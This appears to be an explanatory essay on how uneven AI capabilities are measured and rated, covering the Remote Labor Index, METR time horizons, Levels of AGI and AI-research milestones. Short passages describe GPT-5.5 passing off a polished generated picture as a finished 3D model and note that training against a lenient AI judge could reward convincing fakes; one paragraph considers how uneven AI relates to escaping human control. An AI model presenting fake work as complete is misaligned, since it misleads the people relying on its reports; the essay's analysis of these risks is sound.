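*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the benchmark has 240 projects, worth a combined $144,000, from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

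At the launch, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. By mid-2026, the rate was 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The increase reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. The budget was $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, which needed more to finish because its price was higher.

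An automation rate of 15.8% means that the AI matches or beats the professional on 15.8% of projects, not that it is 15.8% as good as a freelancer. An employer would not guess which projects those are. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a person, the success rate did not fall for longer ones. AI agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music.

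The failures could also be hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed.

Even a very high score would not show that AI could replace freelancers entirely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much professional work is neither.

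### Time horizons across domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses, the model is

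$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the AI's horizon, and $\beta$ describes how strongly length affects success. On METR's own tasks $\beta$ averages about 0.6. A model with a 100-minute horizon would then succeed on about 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute ones.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. Software, science questions and mathematics contests had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

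These figures cover models up to early 2025, and horizons have grown a great deal since, but the growth rates are still useful. If the horizons in two domains double equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same, and the weaker domain reaches any given level after a fixed delay, which METR estimated at about two years for computer use. If the rates differ, the ratio of the faster-growing horizon to the slower one keeps rising. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold while one that doubles every 20 months grows twofold, so the ratio becomes 16 times as large.

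METR considers each of these estimates noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and none covered the main skills of nurses or managers, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Models are uneven within a domain too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Saying that it succeeds on "half of two-hour tasks" would conceal this variation.

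Time horizons also can't serve as a common unit for every domain, because they only work where longer tasks are harder. This was true of competitive programming but barely true of questions about videos, where the length of the video had little effect on success. It wasn't true of the Remote Labor Index.

By May 2026, METR was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new version added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to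 design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the profile is uneven

The most popular explanation for this unevenness is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a computer can assign the score, for instance by running a program or checking a proof, the model can practice an enormous number of times at low cost. Such practice is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm and experts may disagree about it.

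This fits METR's contrast between coding and judgment. The Remote Labor Index provides an example of unreliable automatic scoring. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. A developer who used such a judge for training might teach a model to produce more convincing fakes, like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, instead of better work.

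But checkable rewards can't be the whole explanation. Models still make mistakes when counting the mugs in a picture, even though the count is easy to check automatically. Something else must hold back visual perception, perhaps the training data or the way models process images. The obstacle may sometimes be small. METR cites a computer-use benchmark whose creators attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a weakness in one minor skill may have made models look incompetent across a whole domain.

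Some evidence suggests that developers' choices matter. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 variants of 19 models to produce as many distinct ideas as they could in answer to 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Relative to their results on a test of general creativity, Anthropic's models did well on the scientific questions and OpenAI's did badly. Mathur and colleagues think training data or architecture probably explains the difference, but they varied neither, so the study can't separate the two.

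Morris and colleagues hypothesize that more or different initial training data could smooth a model's capability profile, and that later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could make it more jagged. They suggest measuring unevenness at several stages of development. A developer could use these measurements to test the hypothesis, ideally by comparing two copies of a model, one trained on the checkable tasks and one not.

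### A common factor behind the scores

If one underlying ability determined how well models did at everything, unevenness might disappear as that ability grew. Some evidence points to a shared ability. Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between models' scores for general and scientific creativity, so either score statistically accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. But the two tests are very similar, so their correlation is weak evidence about whether, say, mathematics and vision improve together.

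Even a strong common factor would be compatible with severe unevenness. A simple statistical model with one factor is

$$x_{ij} = a_j + b_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s z-score in domain $j$, $g_i$ is its general ability, $a_j$ is the domain's starting level, $b_j$ is how quickly the domain improves as general ability rises, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the common factor doesn't explain. Suppose three AI models have z-scores of 0, 1 and 2 in mathematics and −3, −2 and −1 in vision. The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every one of them is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision.

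Ignoring $e$, the gap between two domains is

$$(a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 - b_2)\,g$$

As general ability increases, the gap narrows only if the weaker domain improves faster than the stronger one. A correlation between domains can't establish that, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of $b$.

A single score that combines many benchmarks therefore has to be read with care. The research group Epoch AI ranks models by such a score, but when Hong (2026) tested the top two on the group's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the group's standard for employees.

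### Are the gaps closing?

Models are getting better in their weak areas. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam over six months. Robotics has also improved quickly. On a simulated test called RoboDojo, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The same upgrade raised the score on a difficult coding test from 32.4% to 49.1%. Robotics gained more percentage points, but points on the two tests aren't equivalent, so this doesn't prove that the gap between robotics and coding narrowed.

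Mathur and colleagues present evidence in the other direction. In their study, stronger models varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the number of ideas has no upper limit and a model that averages two ideas per question has little room to vary. The spread could grow in absolute terms while staying the same relative to the average.

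The tests introduce biases in both directions. A test made from known failures will make gaps look persistent, especially if its creators keep replacing questions that models have mastered. Google, for example, is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Conversely, METR notes that researchers may create benchmarks mainly for domains where they expect progress soon, which would make weak areas appear to catch up faster than they do.

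Benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can score, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts had implied. If the data are right, the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on messy real work is widening as benchmark scores rise.

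Morris and colleagues expect AI capabilities to remain uneven, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever skills it lacks. So far, there is better evidence that AI systems improve rapidly in their weak domains than that their abilities are converging across domains. This matters because a system could become more dangerous even if its capabilities stay just as uneven.

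## Assigning a general level to an uneven system

A capability profile describes a system with a list of numbers, but people usually want a single word. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). No test is generally accepted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't.

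Brockman and Walsh could agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. That depends on the rule used to convert a capability profile into a general level, particularly on how many weaknesses the rule allows.

### The Levels of AGI framework

The best-known set of levels comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. Their examples date from 2023:

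| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
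| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator. Early versions of the framework called level 4 "Virtuoso".

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, so it is superhuman but narrow. Deep Blue ranks a level below the modern chess engine Stockfish, presumably because it still lost some games to Kasparov. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall.

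Under this scheme, a form of AGI already existed in 2023, so Huang's announcement is hard to interpret without a stated level. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched most existing definitions. They placed OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional.

The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. If 2% of adults can code, an AI at the 99th percentile of all adults is at the 50th percentile of coders, so it is Competent at coding rather than Exceptional.

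Autonomy has its own scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI works without supervision. At levels 1 to 4, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, and then an expert that leads the work with human guidance. Morris and colleagues kept this scale separate from capability because a more capable AI can be given more autonomy but doesn't have to be. They thought full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or ASI, but companies did not wait, and the agents in the Remote Labor Index already work on their own.

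### How many tasks have to reach the level

Morris and colleagues give more than one answer to this question. They define a rating as the minimum performance over "most tasks", and they would assume that a system has reached a given level if it passes the majority of a suitable benchmark at that level. But they decline to choose an explicit cutoff, such as 90% of tasks. They expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and we still consider them generally intelligent.

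Their standard for ruling a system out of a level is much stricter, since an evaluator only has to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, Walsh's example of the eight-year-old could be enough. A system could therefore pass the majority test for a level and still be ruled out by counterexamples.

"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. It also doesn't propose a benchmark, so GPT-6 Astra has no official level.

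Morris's 2026 paper with other colleagues, which introduced the jaggedness index, describes the levels differently. It treats a level as a floor of capability above which spikes rise, and at one point it equates AGI with a floor "across all skills". The two accounts are compatible if the floor excludes a handful of a system's worst tasks. They conflict if "most" means 51%, because a system could then be hopeless at nearly half of all tasks and keep its level, and it would be strange to call that level a floor.

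According to the AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

### One profile under four rules

The choice of rule matters most for a very uneven system. Suppose an AI ranks at the 100th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics (better than everyone), the 99th in coding, the 90th in writing, the 40th in visual perception and the 10th in long-term memory.

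| Rule | Calculation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The lowest score is 10 | Emerging |
| Majority | Three of the five scores are at least 90 | Expert |
| Average | (100 + 99 + 90 + 40 + 10) / 5 = 67.8 | Competent |
| Peak | The highest score is 100 | Superhuman narrow |

An AI at the 10th percentile for memory has a worse memory than nine in ten adults, so even "Emerging" is a generous rating, but the framework's only lower level is for software without AI.

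The floor, majority and peak rules are versions of a single rule with different quotas. If $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $N$ is the number of domains and $t_\ell$ is the percentile that level $\ell$ requires, the system's level is

$$L(q) = \max\left\{\ell : \frac{\text{number of domains with } s_i \ge t_\ell}{N} \ge q\right\}$$

where $q$ is the share of domains that must reach the level. (For Emerging, $t_\ell$ is effectively zero.) With a quota of up to 20%, the invented AI is Superhuman. It is Exceptional up to 40% and Expert up to 60%, and with any higher quota it is Emerging. So "the majority of tasks" and "a very high percentage of tasks", both of which appear in the 2023 framework, put the same system two levels apart. Marcus and Brundage's 80% would also make it Emerging.

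This AI is not rated Competent under any quota, because none of its scores lies between 50 and 90. Only averaging the scores produces that label, which describes none of the system's abilities. An employer who hired the AI as a competent all-rounder would find it either better or worse than expected at every task.

The average is still useful for tracking progress, because it responds to an improvement in any domain (at least until the score there reaches 100). The peak rule is useful as a warning, because an AI's best ability may determine how much it adds to a dangerous project if people can supply whatever it lacks. The majority rule may matter most to a company that can give its staff the tasks the AI does badly, because it shows how much work the company could hand over to the AI. The floor is the most informative for an AI that has to work alone.

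Averaging percentiles also treats every step as equal, though moving from 50 to 51 is a tiny improvement and moving from 99 to 100 could take a system past every specialist alive. Standard deviations are a fairer unit, but the result then depends on how high a superhuman score can go. Suppose abilities follow a normal distribution. If the mathematics score is capped at 3 standard deviations, as in the jaggedness index, the average is 1.01. That is the 84th percentile, so the AI is Competent. If the mathematics score is instead 6.3, the score of the best of eight billion people, the average is 1.67. That is the 95th percentile, so the AI is an Expert.

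### Adding up ten domains

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) average a system's scores across ten domains of ability. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its abilities and its proficiency in them. They adapt their tests from exams that psychologists designed for people, and take the domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

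| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

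In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems. The table is more useful for showing how the method treats unevenness.

Each domain can contribute at most 10 points, so ability beyond the human standard in one domain can't make up for weaknesses in others. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. The cap is sensible in a test for AGI, but it means the score doesn't measure superhuman ability.

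Below that cap, strengths offset weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, yet they calculate the total by adding up the parts' scores. They acknowledge that an AI could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing every score along with the total.

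Although the overall score is an average, only 100% counts as AGI, so a serious gap in any domain disqualifies a system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason that the models tested in 2025 fail the definition. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested rather than a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

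### Stricter ways to average

Between the average and the floor lies a whole family of rules. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalized mean

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $n$ is the number of domains and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. For the invented AI, the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means are 67.8, 51.3 and 32.0, and the minimum is 10. The AI stays Competent under the first two, though only just, and drops to Emerging under the others.

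Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (its total when Hendrycks and colleagues first announced the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that they are close to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, where versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason the share of puzzles a model solves should equal its progress toward AGI.

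Zeros are a more serious problem, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one billionth would have given about 8%, and no fact about GPT-5 makes either value the right one.

Fourati simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% instead of 0 for storing long-term memories. On Hendrycks's published scores, that change would raise the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but the harmonic mean from 0 to about 49%. If strict means such as the harmonic mean are more accurate than the ordinary average, a modest improvement in a system's worst weakness could make it far more capable almost at once, while the ordinary average would barely change.

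### Scales without a total, and a three-part definition

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, doesn't combine its ratings of AI into an overall level. Its AI capability indicators, introduced in 2025, rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and the handling of physical objects. They put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in each area. The separate ratings show unevenness directly, but level 5 means equivalence to humans, so they can't show where AI is superhuman. Each rating also describes the state of the art in its area, so the ratings for language and vision, for example, may describe different systems.

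The same mistake is easy to make with a single company's models. OpenAI announced its proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about how fluids flow, within days of Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra. As the AGI Society points out, a stronger internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only helped formalize and check it. A profile that credited GPT-6 Astra with the discovery would combine two models' abilities into a system that doesn't exist.

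The physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to the label "human-level" partly because people differ too much at any given task for there to be a single human level. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. Aguirre calls this a very high bar, which no individual person meets.

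This scheme handles some kinds of unevenness well. Stockfish is highly intelligent in Aguirre's sense but has no generality, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not autonomous. The scheme is less clear for an AI with gaps in its cognitive abilities. Aguirre's intermediate category, "expert-competitive" AI, performs most tasks at the level of human experts. The invented AI seems to qualify, with three scores out of five at 90 or above. But Aguirre also expects expert-competitive AI to be free of the core limitations of early-2025 AI, and lists continual learning among the abilities that lagged behind, so a memory at the 10th percentile would count heavily against the invented AI.

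Aguirre includes autonomy in the definition of AGI, while Morris and colleagues treat it separately. Aguirre's definition fits his proposal to build powerful "Tool AI" that never combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its drawback for classification is that a model could become an AGI within hours without further training. A developer can often increase a model's autonomy quickly, for instance by giving it access to a computer and no longer requiring human approval.

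### How the choice of domains changes the level

All of these schemes need a list of domains, and the result can depend on how abilities are divided among them. Suppose an evaluator splits the invented AI's visual perception into still pictures and video, and its memory into facts and events. The AI scores 40 in both visual domains and 10 in both memory domains. The system is unchanged, but only three of its seven scores are now at least 90, so under the majority rule it falls from Expert to Emerging.

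The average is steadier and falls only to 55.6, which is still Competent. An evaluator changing the weights would have to give memory about 45% of the total to bring the original average below 50. Leaving domains out has a larger effect. Without vision and memory, the average is 96.3, which makes the AI an Expert. The floor is also biased, because adding domains can lower it but never raise it, and any system will do badly at something on a long enough list.

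Basing the list on psychology doesn't remove this freedom. The version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones because they wanted to measure minds rather than bodies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability and half to four kinds of reasoning. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) justifies the same weights by citing research that roots human thought in perception and action.

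An AI with perfect mental abilities but no sensory or motor ability would score 50% on that scheme. If the scheme's five domains were weighted equally, it would score 80%. If Hendrycks and colleagues' list had no sensory domains either, the same AI could score 100% on it. The theory may be well respected, but that doesn't justify one set of weights over another, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sensibly asks researchers to disclose such choices separately.

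None of these lists has a separate entry for hacking or for designing pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" separately, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

### Should a profile replace the level?

There is a strong case for dropping the general level. The invented AI can be rated anything from Emerging to Superhuman, depending on a rule that most people who use these words never state. A security agency and an employer would also care about different parts of its profile. Fourati concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and two others who wrote Levels of AGI, have since proposed a cognitive profile of ten faculties.

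The best reason to keep a general level is that a system's floor helps predict what it can do on its own. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues argue that an AI with an Emerging floor is less likely to have a large effect on society, even if it has impressive spikes, because it probably needs some minimum level of memory or planning to use them. A complicated attack, for example, would require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A very uneven AI may need people to make up for its weaknesses, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a more even one.

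But a weakness matters only for tasks that depend on it, so a better predictor would be a floor for each task:

$$F(T) = \min_{i \in R(T)} s_i$$

where $R(T)$ is the set of domains that task $T$ requires. For the invented AI, proving a theorem and checking it by computer might require only mathematics and coding, so the floor for that task is 99. Running a company for a year would also require memory, and the floor would be 10. The general floor is the worst case over all tasks. It is a good guide to whether the AI could replace a person completely and a poor guide to whether it could do one particular dangerous thing.

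The floor also depends on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers can't use this adapter, which is a fair complaint about the ranking. But the higher score is still good evidence of what the system can do, because OpenAI achieved it with the same model.

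Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Their main example is giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once because it can't store new memories. They considered this workaround too inefficient for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Their warning is reasonable if the question is whether the AI has a human-like mind, but if the question is how much power it has, a workaround that completes the task is as good as the missing ability, at least until the task becomes too demanding for the workaround.

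Morris and colleagues don't recommend relying on the floor alone, because a spike could take anyone who did by surprise. They suggest that an AI with a floor of "Competent" and the right spikes could replace workers in some sectors well before Expert AGI. For most purposes, the floor is worth reporting if it comes with the domain that sets it, the tools the system had, and the height of the spikes. The invented AI would be "Emerging, limited by long-term memory, with superhuman mathematics and exceptional coding". Its memory and vision are worth watching, because if both improved to the 50th percentile, its floor would rise to Competent, and it could start to use its mathematics and coding in long projects that it now fails at.

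## Testing for an automated coder and an automated AI researcher

Some forecasters now try to predict when AI will be able to do one particular job, rather than when it will reach a general level of capability. The best known are the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the term AGI with more precise milestones.

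Predictions about general levels of AI capability are very sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey that the group cites, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do nearly everything that automating all occupations requires, so the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from the respondents' views about AI.

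The group chose the job of AI research. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they chose it because AI's other capabilities may improve very quickly once AI can do AI research. The group forecasts coding first because it expects AI to take over coding before any other large part of that job.

Milestones like these work for an AI with uneven abilities because they depend only on the abilities the job requires. An AI could replace every programmer at an AI company even if it couldn't count the mugs in a picture.

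The idea predates the current milestones. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA covers every science, including those that depend on laboratories, whereas AI research happens almost entirely on computers.

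OpenAI has similar goals. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might totally fail. The first date has passed, but Altman set no test for what counts as an "intern". A model that writes code and runs experiments under supervision arguably qualifies already, though someone who expects an intern to learn on the job over several months could disagree.

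### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, has the "superhuman coder" (SC) as its first major milestone. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the full definition. To have an SC, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would need to be able to run 15,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 450,000 copies of its best engineer.

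In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which only has to replace the engineers the company actually has. The later milestones form a ladder:

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | How the group makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI project's coding | Match today's human coders working without AI, using 5% of the project's computing power |
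| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All AI research and development | Be an AC, and match a research staff in which everyone has the top researcher's taste, using another 1% |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI research far beyond any human | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | Automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation with a large tech company's resources |
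| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than anyone | Do those jobs at a level that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

A coder carries out experiments that someone else has chosen, while a researcher also needs the research taste to choose them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100 times but AI research as a whole only about five times, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide which ones were worthwhile.

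They also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. The order of the milestones is therefore partly a prediction about which skills AI will gain first. A system with brilliant research taste but mediocre coding would not meet any of the milestones, since a SAR must also be an AC.

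The term "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) can mislead, because a SAR needs only the research taste of the best human researcher, a level Arbital's scale would call high-human. The April 2025 definition also required a SAR to be 30 times as fast as the best researcher and 30 times as numerous as the staff, but the December version dropped both conditions.

### What "twice the gap" means

Suppose a company's median researcher scores 100 on some measure of research skill and its best researcher scores 150. The gap is 50 points, and a SIAR has to exceed the best researcher by twice that:

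$$S_{\text{SIAR}} = S_{\text{top}} + 2\,(S_{\text{top}} - S_{\text{median}}) = 150 + 2 \times 50 = 250$$

This assumes that a single number can describe research skill, and that ten points represent the same amount of skill at 240 as at 110. Nobody can check the second assumption, because no researcher has scored near 240.

The December 2025 definition uses standard deviations instead of scores. It ranks the AI among an unlimited number of hypothetical researchers drawn from the process that produced the company's staff. If the best real researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR must be 9 above it, a level that only about one in nine billion billion of these researchers would reach.

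Turning this rank back into a level of skill requires another assumption about how skill is distributed. If skill follows a normal distribution, 9 standard deviations corresponds to a score of 250, as before. If the logarithm of skill follows a normal distribution, so that each step up multiplies skill instead of adding to it, the score is 100 × 1.5³, or about 338.

The April 2025 definition measured the gap on a logarithmic scale, so it also gives 338. But it also describes a SIAR as "2 doublings more above the top researcher" than the top researcher is above the median, which would make the score 900. The two descriptions agree only if the best researcher is four times as good as the median, which is close to the group's estimates for research taste.

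The bar also depends on whom the company employs. If replacing its weaker researchers raised the median to 120, the gap would shrink to 30 points and the bar would fall from 250 to 210, even though AI research would be no easier. For ASI, the group reduces this problem by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained for the relevant profession.

### Would the company sooner lose its engineers or its AI?

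The simplest test for the automated coder (AC) milestone is whether an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for the SAR milestone, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

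This test covers the whole job, including chores that no benchmark measures, and it doesn't need a scale. But no company is going to carry it out, so the answer is always somebody's guess. Engineers who have relied on AI agents for years would also struggle at first without them, and a company might keep the AI just to avoid that disruption. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that the definition is meant to exclude such disruption, but it's hard to see how anyone could exclude it from a real decision.

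Human engineers could still be useful after an AI passes the test, because the test compares AI alone with people alone. A company that could do without its engineers might still do better with both.

Anthropic evidently wants more people as well as more AI, but its reported figures don't show which it would give up if it couldn't have both. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of the company's own use of Claude first exceeded its monthly spending on staff in April 2026. That comparison uses the prices Anthropic charges customers, which may be well above its costs, and leaves out stock-based pay. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the number of employees rose from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

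### Time horizons as a test

Forecasters would prefer a number they can measure now and extrapolate. For the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's time horizons, which describe the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

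How much this disagreement matters depends on how horizons grow. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_n = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

In March 2025 the best model's horizon was 15 minutes, at a success rate of 80%, and the forecast's median doubling time was 4.5 months. Its faster scenario made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, so $r$ was 0.9. Leaving aside the forecast's other adjustments, and counting 2,000 working hours to a year, these figures give the following dates:

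| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
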